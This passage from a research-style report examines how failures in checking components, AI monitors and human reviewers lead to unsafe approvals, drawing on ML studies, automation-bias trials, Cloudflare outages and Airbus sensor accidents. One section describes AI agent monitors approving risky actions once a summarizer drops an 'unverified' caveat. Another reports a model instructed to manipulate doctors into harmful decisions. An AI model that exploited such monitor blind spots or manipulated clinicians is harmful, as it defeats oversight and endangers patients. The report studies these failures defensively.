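The two-stage design did not cause the direction of the errors either. When the researchers added the noise to a single model doing the whole task, its share of missed damage fell from 8.8% to 2.7%, and its share of false alarms rose from 28% to 68%. This noise happened to push both systems toward "damaged". A fault that pushed the first model toward "healthy" would have the opposite effect, because the second model never sees the cases that the first one stops. If the first model always answered "healthy", the system would reject every claim.

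The test also assumes that the system has a clean copy of the photograph. Noise from a farmer's camera would be in the original and would reach both models. The last row of the table covers this case, in which the second model does no better than if the noise had affected it alone.

Noise at the second model did not increase unsafe acceptance, because a damaged crop was still classed as damaged whichever cause the model chose. The wrong cause would matter to an insurer that covers only drought, or to a farmer who needs to know whether to water or weed.

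### Taking the more severe verdict

If two specialists disagree, the system can adopt the more cautious verdict. *Harnessing Disagreement* (McDonnell, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 82,332 records of network traffic, which two models rated as normal or as a threat of low, medium or high severity. One model combines 500 decision trees, and the other looks up the five most similar past records. Rating a threat too low is the unsafe error, because security staff may then ignore it.

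The researchers compared the cautious rule with averaging the two models' probabilities. The figure for averaging under disagreement follows from their totals.

| Combiner | Too low, models disagree | Too low, models agree | Too low, share of all records | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability | about 2,330 | 1,625 | 4.8% | 80.8% |
| More severe verdict | 168 | 1,625 | 2.2% | 79.4% |

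The cautious rule removed 92.8% of the ratings that were too low when the two models disagreed. The other 168 remained because both models' ratings were too low, though different. The rule removed none of the errors on which the models agreed, because neither model had given a more severe rating to adopt.

Of the low ratings that remained after the rule was applied, 90.6% were unanimous. McDonnell and colleagues present this as evidence that monitoring disagreement misses most dangerous errors. The percentage is high partly because the rule had already removed most of the non-unanimous ones. Under averaging, the same 1,625 unanimous errors were about 41% of the total.

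A second safeguard is meant to catch some of the errors that both models make. If both rate a record as normal but their combined probabilities are uncertain, the system sends it to an analyst. This happened with 5,590 records. Assuming that analysts judge all of these correctly, the share of records rated too low fell from 2.2% to 1.7%, with about 14 reviews for each error caught. The reported accuracy with both safeguards was only 73.6%, apparently because harmless records sent to review count as rated too high.

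McDonnell and colleagues injected no faults, but their results for each model alone show how a stuck model would affect the system under the cautious rule. A model stuck on "normal" never supplies the more severe verdict, so the system follows the other model.

| State of the two models | Rated too low | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 2.2% | 79.4% |
| Lookup model stuck on "normal" | 3.8% | 80.7% |
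| Decision trees stuck on "normal" | 6.1% | 80.3% |

Either failure would raise accuracy slightly while making dangerous errors more common, as a specialist stuck on approve does in a unanimous vote.

Improving one of the models can also weaken the safeguard. When the researchers used more decision trees and fewer input features, that model's accuracy rose from 80.3% to 80.7%. The two models then disagreed on 13.8% of records instead of 15.3%, and the share of low ratings rose from 1.8% to 2.2%. In data on hospital readmissions, the pattern was the same, but the share of low ratings rose only from 13.7% to 13.8%. These two small changes are weak evidence that better models generally make this kind of monitoring worse.

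Replacing the lookup model with a different type of classifier increased disagreement on the network data to 23%. Low ratings fell by 0.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 6.4 points. On the hospital data, the same replacement agreed with the decision trees much more often than the lookup model had, and low ratings rose by 3.1 points. Models that use different methods do not necessarily make different mistakes, so a designer has to measure whether they do on the given task.

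### A warning lost on the way to the checker

A checker can work as designed and still approve an unsafe action if an earlier component has removed the information it needs. *Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) tested a chain of language models around an AI agent. One model summarized the agent's proposed action, another shortened the summary for storage, and a monitor read the result and approved or refused the action.

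Each proposal included a claim that the action was authorized and a note that the claim was unverified. Forty actions, such as giving a contractor access to company data, were risky without real authorization, so the monitor was supposed to refuse them. Another 16, such as restarting a test server, were routine, and the monitor was supposed to approve them. Hu compared monitors that received the original note with monitors that received the output of the chain.

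| Monitor | Risky actions approved: original note | Risky actions approved: after the chain | Routine actions refused: original note | Routine actions refused: after the chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5% | 81% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4% | 67% | 47% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0% | 57% | 100% | 0% |

These are the average probabilities that the monitor assigned to each answer. The original note made the monitors cautious about everything, and Qwen2.5-14B refused every routine action along with the risky ones. Without the note, they approved every routine action and most risky ones. The monitors did not separate the two kinds of action well in either condition.

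On this test set, losing the note lowered Llama's accuracy from about 80% to 42%. In live use, most requests may be routine. If 95% were, the same fault would raise Llama's accuracy from 46% to 96%.

Most of the loss occurred when models compressed text for storage. Hu had two stronger models judge whether each output still showed that the authorization was unverified. Five summarizers lost this information completely in 10% to 13% of outputs, and most of those losses came from the smallest one. Five models that compressed text for storage lost it in 36% to 90% of outputs. A typical failure was to reduce the claim and its caveat to a statement that the action was authorized.

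The chain also changed the length and tone of the text, so Hu ran a separate test that changed only the wording around the claim. Removing the note that marked it as an unverified claim by the agent's planner raised approval of risky actions from 5% to 60% for Llama and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. This supports the idea that the missing note caused much of the damage. The note gave some other monitors little protection, and Mistral-7B approved every risky action even when the note was present.

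Putting the note back at the end of the text helped only a little. Llama's approval of risky actions fell from 81% to 75%, and the other two monitors improved by 7 and 10 points. A better summarizer preserved the wording 98% of the time instead of 59%, but two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of risky actions. The caveat often survived in a separate sentence at the end, where it no longer clearly referred to the authorization.

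Hu also instructed monitors to accept only verified authorization. This eliminated the effect of losing the note for two of the Qwen models, but it increased the effect for a smaller one and made Llama refuse many safe actions even when their authorization was verified. Hu recommends storing the verification status as a separate data field attached to the claim, but did not test this. The monitor would need to handle an empty field as carefully as a missing detector score. If it treated an empty field as "unverified", it would refuse or ask for evidence instead of approving the action.

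### A checker that overlooks the true situation

A checker may also fail because it never considers the possibility that matters. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) simulated a checker for agents that act on stored memories. In one example, an agent remembers that a folder contains only temporary files and proposes to delete them. The memory may still be correct, or someone may have started using the folder for shared results.

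The checker lists the plausible situations and approves an action only if it is safe in all of them. If no action qualifies, it makes a harmless check, such as looking up who owns the folder, or declines to act. If the list contains the true situation with probability at least 1 − α, the probability of an unsafe action is at most α, because an approved action can be unsafe only when the true situation is missing from the list.

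The bound becomes weaker if the component that proposes situations overlooks the true one with probability β. The probability of an unsafe action is then at most

β + (1 − β)α.

Akewar and Ranjan set α to 5% and deliberately left out the true situation in some cases.

| True situation left out | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed correctly | Cases declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0% |
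| 2.0% | 3.9% | 96.1% | 0% |
| 5.0% | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0% |
| 10.1% | 10.1% | 89.9% | 0% |

These rates imply that about three-quarters of the omissions ended in an unsafe action. The checker never declined, because removing a possibility makes the remaining list look more certain. If the list omits the possibility that the folder may now be shared, every situation on it permits the deletion, and looking up the owner appears unnecessary. Calibrating the list more carefully cannot help, because it does not add the missing situation.

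The simulation had only three to six possible situations per case, exact knowledge of which actions were safe, and checks that always gave correct answers. It shows how the failure works but gives no estimate of how often a real agent would overlook the true situation.

### When a checker finds nothing

In programs that verify references in scientific papers, much depends on what a missing result means. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such programs on real and false references. Some of the false ones were entirely invented, and others had incorrect details, such as the wrong author or venue. The paper's own rule-based program gave a verdict on 86% of the references in the main test and caught 99.2% of the false ones within that group.

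When Kim and colleagues counted each abstention as "valid", the detection rate fell to 82.0%. Unsafe acceptance was thus either 0.8% or 18.0%, depending on how abstentions were counted. The reported rates imply that the program wrongly passed about 4 of roughly 600 false references and gave no verdict on about 105. Almost all of the 18% therefore comes from treating a missing verdict as approval, the same mistake that occurred with the image detectors that returned zero.

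Passing the unresolved references to a language model worked much better. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system accepted 1.0% of false references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of real ones. These are best-case results, because the researchers developed the rule-based program alongside the test.

Language models that looked up references in databases tended to make the opposite mistake, flagging real references as false. Without lookups, GPT-5.1 missed 16.3% of false references and wrongly flagged 41.1% of real ones. With up to five lookups per reference, it missed only 3.3% but wrongly flagged 47.8%. Kim and colleagues observed that these models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match, although a real paper can be missing from one database and present in another.

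A checker that behaves this way would be vulnerable to an outage. If a tool returns an empty list when its database is down, the checker receives the same output as for an invented reference and may wrongly reject every paper it looks up. The tool should return "database unavailable" instead, so that the checker can retry or abstain. The image detector's zero caused unsafe acceptances for the same reason, because the value returned on failure was also a valid result.

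### Accuracy and unsafe acceptance compared

The harm from a failed check also depends on what other checks remain. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an agent behind a main layer of fixed rules and an added layer that sends suspicious actions to a person. On a scale from 0 to 10, harm rose from about 0.2 to 0.69 as the added layer lost all its coverage, and from 0.69 to 10 as the main layer lost all its coverage.

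The table compares the faults. The accuracy figures for the crop photographs, the action monitor and the reference checker are derived from the rates those studies report.

| Component | Fault | Change in accuracy | Change in unsafe acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image detectors | Half of the scores missing | 98.1% to 73.3% | Not measured |
| Image detectors | Half of the scores replaced with zero | 98.1% to 69.7% | Not measured |
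| Crop cascade, first model | Noise, earlier run | 83% to 76% | 3.1% to 0.3% |
| Crop cascade, first model | Noise, later run | 84% to 77% | 2.2% to 2.4% |
| Crop cascade, second model | Noise | F1 score for drought: 0.893 to 0.568 | None (2.2%) |
| Traffic rating, lookup model | Stuck on "normal" (calculated) | 79.4% to 80.7% | 2.2% to 3.8% of all cases |
| Action monitor (Llama) | "Unverified" note lost | 80% to 42% | 5% to 81% |
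| Memory checker | True situation left out in 10.1% of cases | 97.4% to 89.9% | 2.6% to 10.1% of all cases |
| Reference checker | Abstentions counted as "valid" | 97% to 88% | 0.8% to 18.0% |
| Added layer of human review | All coverage lost | Not measured | Not measured (harm: 0.2 to 0.69) |
| Main layer of fixed rules | All coverage lost | Not measured | Not measured (harm: 0.69 to 10) |

The rates for traffic rating and the memory checker are shares of all cases, so they look small next to the other rates, which are shares of the unsafe cases. The two rates for the reference checker also cover different sets of references, because the first leaves out those without a verdict.

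## Experiments in which a person receives wrong advice from a model

Escalation helps only if the reviewer notices what the specialists got wrong. But the reviewer usually sees the specialists' outputs and may believe them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it.

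*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that this bias produces two kinds of error. A person who follows a wrong suggestion makes an *error of commission*, as when the retailer's identity specialist reports "genuine" for an impostor and the reviewer pays. A person who misses a problem because the system did not flag it makes an *error of omission*. For example, the specialist might highlight suspicious parts of a document but not the forged date, and the reviewer never looks at the date.

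In the refund example with a missing specialist, escalation stopped being worthwhile once reviewers approved 4.75% of unsafe requests. In experiments, people who receive wrong advice usually err far more often than that, although most of the tasks are harder than checking a refund.

### Nurses judging emergencies

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Their paper, *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* on 18 June 2025, according to Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025).

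Each participant reviewed 10 historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Good performance meant high ratings for patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings for the others. All participants saw a chart of vital signs, lab results and demographic data. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) lists four conditions:

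1. The chart alone
2. The chart with a predicted probability that the patient would soon need emergency care
3. The chart with AI annotations that marked relevant data
4. The chart with both

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports how participants performed with AI predictions that ranged from very accurate to badly misleading. They did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones.

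A loss of more than 100% is possible because the score measures how well participants told emergencies from other cases. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60% improvement widens the gap to 4.8 points. A 100% loss closes it, and a 120% loss reverses it, leaving the nurse slightly more worried about the patients who are not in danger.

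Adding explanatory annotations to a prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations without a prediction improved some judgments and harmed others, as predictions did, but the effect was weaker.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses handled easily without it, so a human check should have worked well there. But participants who saw misleading predictions rated emergencies as routine and routine cases as emergencies. Later analyses by the researchers suggest that participants could not reliably tell right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers do not think the participants were lazy or knowingly left the decision to the algorithm.

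This harm may not be visible in an average. If four out of five predictions improve judgment by 60% and the fifth worsens it by 108%, the average is a 26% improvement, so a hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool.

Licensed nurses made up less than 3% of the participants, so the study provides little evidence about experienced staff. The results also do not translate directly into an unsafe acceptance rate, because a concern rating is not a decision.

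### Radiologists with different levels of experience

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious the image looks. The radiologists thought an AI system had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the supposed system credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

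The radiologists did not read the same mammograms without suggestions, so the difference between their results with right and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm from bad advice. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI had marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery. The last two columns show how often readers rated these scans as normal.

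| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Scans rated normal, no AI | Scans rated normal, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. On the brain scans, false alarms seemed to have no effect on the most experienced readers. That result comes from only 30 readings per condition, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

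The three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate when the model's suggestions were correct. A manager who assessed reviewers only while the model was working correctly would therefore have little idea which of them could catch its mistakes.

### Doctors with advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

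| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages cover all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three altered cases, the loss in those cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the leading diagnosis. The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. Because the trial had no untrained group and no group working without AI, it cannot show whether the training helped or whether the flawed advice was worse than no advice.

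*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment with 225 doctors. A model instructed to steer the doctors toward harmful choices raised their rate of harmful decisions from 2% to 49%, and experience did not clearly protect them. A broken model without such instructions would probably be less persuasive.

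Reviewers may not know when they have been misled. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision aid suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested a wrong one, but their confidence did not vary with the aid's accuracy. A system that requests a second check only when the reviewer is unsure would therefore miss many of these errors.

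*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but some of it was labelled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had, so replacing a model with a human adviser would not remove the risk if that adviser were wrong as often.

### Problems that the model does not flag

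The false aneurysm marks test only errors of commission. The misleading predictions in the nursing study are also wrong suggestions, because the tool showed a number for every patient and a low number suggests that the patient is safe. Errors of omission arise with tools that show something only when they detect a problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that older automated systems in aviation and monitoring have led people to make both kinds of error.

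In radiology, computer-aided detection software marks suspicious areas on an image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* cites evidence that incorrect marks made readers miss cancers they had found without the software. A reader who treats the marks as complete has less reason to search the rest of the image.

To measure omissions, an experimenter has to remove a correct flag and compare people's readings of the case with unaided readings of the same case. Planting a false flag measures whether people accept a false alarm. Both tests would understate the seriousness of omissions in a system that escalates only flagged cases, because no person sees an unsafe case that lacks a flag.

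### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that people over-rely on a model less when they record their own answer before seeing the model's. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure with 46 dermatology doctors. Each doctor answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the model's answer with its sources and could change their own. The errors were the model's own rather than ones planted by the researchers.

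Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The study's counts also make it possible to separate the questions by whether the model was right:

| Model's answer | Decisions | Doctor right before advice | Doctor right after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |

Although the doctors had decided first, they ended up with the right answer in only a third of the 92 cases where the model was wrong. In 44 of those cases, the doctor had also been wrong at first, and none of those answers improved. The model alone was right 87.5% of the time, more often than the doctors with its help. This was because the doctors fixed 31 of its errors but gave wrong answers to 67 questions it had answered correctly.

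The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it does not show how much deciding first helped. The reviewer has to do the whole task before looking at the model's output, so the output saves no time. A retailer might accept that for large refunds but not for every escalated request. But unlike ratings of the model's advice, deciding first makes the reviewer look for problems that the model never flagged.

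### Explanations, second opinions and feedback

Explanations can increase over-reliance, but *Trusting the Tool* reports that they reduce it when checking the model's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A link to the exact line in the courier's record might therefore help a refund reviewer more than a paragraph of reasoning.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors followed the model more often when a source seemed to support it, whether the model was right or wrong. When the doctor was right and the model wrong, the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 15 of 23 cases if a source seemed to support the model, but in only 2 of 25 if none did. Doctors adopted the model's correct answer 76.9% of the time when a source seemed to support it and 34.0% otherwise. The doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so some may have rated it generously because the answer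 had already persuaded them.

Another remedy is to warn the reviewer about specific outputs. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomized 72 doctors with AI training. The doctors could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, and its advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and colored traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was an average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

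The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could have caused the gain. The light also requires three more models for each case, and it would give false reassurance when all three make the same mistake as the first, as the seven medical systems did with the hip fracture.

In the first of two experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), 105 doctors each decided whether to give a fictitious drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The classification was meaningless, because in each group 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. After each decision, the doctors saw whether the patient had recovered.

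The doctors gave the drug to 89% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, although the correct rating was 50 for both. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 14 of the other 30, so the doctors' own choices made the false classification look true. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect on anyone, and the doctors did not notice.

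A refund reviewer would face a similar problem. If the reviewer refuses refunds to most customers whom a faulty specialist labels suspicious, few of those customers get a chance to show they were honest. The retailer would have to pay to investigate a random sample of the labeled cases, whatever the reviewer decided.

Designers can also make disagreement easier. In a randomized experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If approving a refund takes one click and refusing it requires a written explanation, the retailer encourages reviewers to accept the specialists' mistakes. Removing the explanation, however, leaves the retailer without a record of why it refused the customer. Dratsch also suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, according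 to RSNA News, but the mammography experiment did not test this.

### Rare failures at work

The experiments contain far more errors than a working system should. The suggestions were wrong for 30% of the mammograms in the main set, and the doctors who received flawed recommendations got wrong advice in half of their cases. People who see several obvious mistakes in an hour may become suspicious, while a reviewer whose model has been right for months may stop checking. If so, the experiments underestimate automation bias in the workplace.

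Other features could have the opposite effect. Gaube and colleagues' experiment used only eight cases, and their paper, *Do as AI say*, acknowledges that a web-based task cannot fully capture the risk in a real decision or doctors' conversations about patients. Participants may follow advice more readily when no patient can come to harm and no colleague is there to object. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying the mammography figures directly to practice, partly because the AI system was simulated. The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice changes people's judgments, but they cannot provide the miss rate a designer needs to calculate the value of escalation.

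A larger experiment of the same kind would not easily solve the problem. The 27 radiologists made 1,080 readings of the main set, 324 of them with a wrong suggestion. If suggestions were wrong only once in 1,000 cases, the same number of readings would include about one wrong suggestion.

An employer can better estimate how often reviewers miss a model's errors in real work by adding known wrong outputs to their normal work and stopping the resulting decisions before they take effect. One test per working day would give about 200 results in 10 months, enough to estimate a miss rate of 20% to within about 6 percentage points. The tests take up reviewers' time. They may also keep reviewers more alert than natural errors would, in which case the measured rate would apply only while the tests continued.

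## Records of component failure in deployed systems

Reports by operators and accident investigators describe unplanned faults in systems with real users, whereas in experiments researchers choose the faults. Two of the cases here come from the internet company Cloudflare and two from aviation.

### Cloudflare's bot detector

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and filters out unwanted visits. It uses a machine-learning model to give every request a *bot score*, which estimates whether an automated program sent it. Website owners can set rules that block requests based on this score. The combiner is the proxy, the software that every request passes through. It runs the bot model and other security modules, and applies each owner's rules.

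The model reads its list of input features from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every few minutes and sends to its whole network. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which caused the query that builds this file to return duplicate entries. The file normally lists about 60 features, but the faulty version exceeded the software's limit of 200.

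Cloudflare was running two versions of the proxy at the time. The new one crashed and returned error pages for all traffic that depended on the bot module. The old one kept working but gave every request a score of zero, which marked all of them as bots. The image detectors of Singh and colleagues also returned zero when they failed, but on their scale zero meant "real", so they failed open.

| Part of the network | What it did | Effect |
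|---|---|---|
| New proxy | Returned errors | Visitors could not load the sites |
| Old proxy, owner blocks bots | Scored everyone zero | Rules blocked many real visitors |
| Old proxy, owner ignores the score | Scored everyone zero | None |
| Access, a login service | Returned errors | Most new logins failed, but existing sessions continued |
| Email Security | Continued without one source of reputation data | Spam detection became less accurate |

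Failing closed was reasonable for the login service, because failing open would have admitted people without checking who they were. But on an ordinary news site, an error page does more harm than a few unwanted bots.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, but engineers took about two hours to become confident that the feature file was the cause. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

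Cloudflare's engineers initially suspected an attack, partly because the fault was intermittent at first. The company was updating the database in stages, and the file was faulty only when the query ran on an updated part. The network could therefore recover or fail again every five minutes, which is unusual for an internal error. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on separate infrastructure, went down at the same time by coincidence.

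At 13:05 they switched two services to an older version of the proxy, which had the same fault but did less damage. They later stopped distributing new feature files and, at 14:30, sent out an earlier file that worked.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, identifies two places where a better default would probably have protected customers. The module that read the file could have used validated default values. The proxy could also have let traffic through with a passable classification when the module failed.

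Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reports that this work is complete. If a service cannot read a new configuration, it now keeps the last working one where possible, which the company calls "fail stale". If no working version is available, the service fails open or closed, depending on whether reduced service is better than none. The bot model fails open. Configuration changes also go out gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects problems. Cloudflare predicts that the same faulty file would now affect only a small percentage of traffic, but this is not a test result.

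Using the old file makes sense here because a feature list a few hours old is nearly as good as a new one. Failing open is a harder choice because a website that uses bot scores to stop automated password guessing might prefer to turn visitors away. Cloudflare has said that some services will probably let customers choose.

### A filter that failed when engineers switched part of it off

On 5 December 2025, before Cloudflare had finished these changes, part of its web application firewall also failed. The firewall blocks requests that contain known kinds of attack. The part that failed uses written rules, not a learned model.

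In its post-mortem of that outage, Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers wanted to turn off an internal tool for testing new rules. They used a kill switch meant for malfunctioning rules, but they had never used it on a rule that runs other rules. The old proxy correctly skipped the rule but then tried to read its result, which didn't exist, so it returned an error for every affected request.

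The outage affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. TechInformed reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the chatbot site Claude.ai were among the services that went down. The engineers reversed the change, and Cloudflare stopped all other changes to its network until it had better ways to undo them.

This time the new proxy was unaffected. In November the old proxy had done less damage, so neither version was the safer fallback for both faults. The case also shows a risk in removing suspect specialists, as the supervisor tested by Yang and colleagues does. The combiner may not work without the specialist, and an operator who has never tested this may find out only in an emergency.

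### One faulty unit on Qantas flight 72

The aviation cases involve sensors and computers with fixed rules rather than learned models, but they are useful here because the computers compare three sources and have to select which ones to use.

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth. Three units supplied its flight control computers with measurements, including the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the computers push the nose down.

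One unit began sending brief, wrong values marked as valid. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), the unit's angle-of-attack reading jumped to 50.6° when the true value was about 2.3°. The unit had probably labelled one measurement's value as another. Investigators could not determine what triggered this.

For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three units. They treated the angle of attack differently because sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right side of the aircraft. If the aircraft slips sideways, both can be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1. The designers avoided this common-cause failure by using the average of sensors 1 and 2, and they added a filter to keep one bad value from distorting it:

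1. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much from the median, the computer kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
2. If a sensor differed too much for more than one second, the computer rejected its unit for the rest of the flight.
3. At the end of the 1.2 seconds, the computer accepted the current average once without comparing it with the median.

This filter could handle a single spike or a lasting error. But on flight 72, one spike ended in less than a second, and another was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out. The computer averaged 50.6° and 2.3°, got about 26°, and pushed the nose down. The median would have stayed near 2.3° because the other two units were working normally.

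The backup computers did not prevent a second dive less than three minutes later. Each computer has two channels that check each other, and because they read the sensors at slightly different times, their results disagreed during the first dive. Control then passed to other computers, but these used the same faulty readings and the same filter. The pilots' control inputs had no effect on the pitch for about 1.8 seconds in the first dive and 2.8 seconds in the second.

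The ATSB reports that the accident injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew members. Twelve people had serious injuries. The first dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt into the ceiling.

Simulation can help show whether a fault caused an accident, since investigators cannot repeat the accident without the fault. Airbus simulated the flight and found that neither turbulence nor the pilots' inputs could explain the first dive, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart reproduced the recorded movements.

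Airbus first gave crews a procedure for dealing with a faulty unit. It then redesigned the algorithm so that wrong data from any one unit cannot affect it (ATSB, 2011). The manufacturer of the units also improved their self-tests.

### Two matching faults on XL Airways Germany flight 888T

When Airbus developed the A330, it considered what would happen if two sensors were wrong by a similar amount at the same time. The computers would reject the correct sensor and use the two wrong ones. According to the ATSB, Airbus considered a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable", which the certification guidance defines as less than once in a billion flight hours.

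Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on another Airbus model, an A320, froze at almost the same angle. XL Airways Germany was about to return the leased aircraft to Air New Zealand, and the crew was checking its systems on a flight from Perpignan, France. Three days earlier, workers had rinsed the aircraft without protecting the sensors. David and Sartorius (2011), in *Hands across the sea*, describe the investigation by the French accident bureau, the BEA, where both worked. Water had entered the two sensors and froze during the flight, so they could not move.

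Albright reproduces the findings of BEA's *Accident on 27 November 2008 off the coast of Canet-Plage* (2010). Two angle-of-attack sensors stuck at 4.2° and 3.8°, normal values for cruising. Because they agreed, the monitoring system did not warn the crew. When the aircraft later slowed and its real angle of attack increased, the sensors still showed cruising values, so the automatic protection against stalling did not activate. The display also showed minimum speeds that were too low.

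The third sensor still worked, and it alone was enough to set off the stall warning. The protection followed a different rule, under which the two sensors that agreed disabled it.

Two sensors again froze on an A321 in 2014. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* reports that investigators found the system had already rejected the third unit.

A separate check on flight 888T did detect a discrepancy between two estimates of the aircraft's weight. One computer estimated the weight from the angle of attack, and another calculated it from the takeoff weight and the fuel used. A message to check the weight appeared, but the crew did not notice it. The comparison worked because the second estimate did not depend on the frozen sensors.

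The crew was testing the protection that had failed. Airbus's manual for acceptance flights specified 14,000 feet for this check, but the crew improvised it at about 4,000 feet. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, under the manual, crews should also be ready for the tested system to malfunction and decide beforehand how to stop the test. The pilots instead let the aircraft slow down and waited for the protection to activate.

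When the stall warning sounded, the captain added thrust and tried to lower the nose. By then, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabilizer to its full nose-up position. The flight control system soon switched to a mode without automatic trim, and the captain did not adjust the stabilizer by hand. He lost control, and the aircraft crashed into the sea about a minute after the first warning, killing all seven people on board. The frozen sensors, the low altitude, the lack of special training and the position of the stabilizer all helped cause the crash.

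The BEA made four recommendations, which covered flights without paying passengers, the testing of equipment before approval, changes between flight control modes, and recovery from an approaching stall. None was about how computers choose between disagreeing sensors.

Two matching errors can also cause the opposite failure, activating the protection when it should not activate. A directive in the archive of EASA, the European regulator, *Angle of attack sensors simultaneous positioning at high angle* (1991), required inspections or modifications of early A320s to prevent this. After the 2014 incident, Airbus warned operators that flying faster could activate the protection if two or three sensors were blocked at the same angle.

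### What incident records can and cannot measure

Incident records show interactions that designers and testers may not think of. Airbus had reviewed, analyzed and tested the A330's flight control system without finding the problem with spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The system would have passed a fault-injection test that used a single spike or a constant wrong value.

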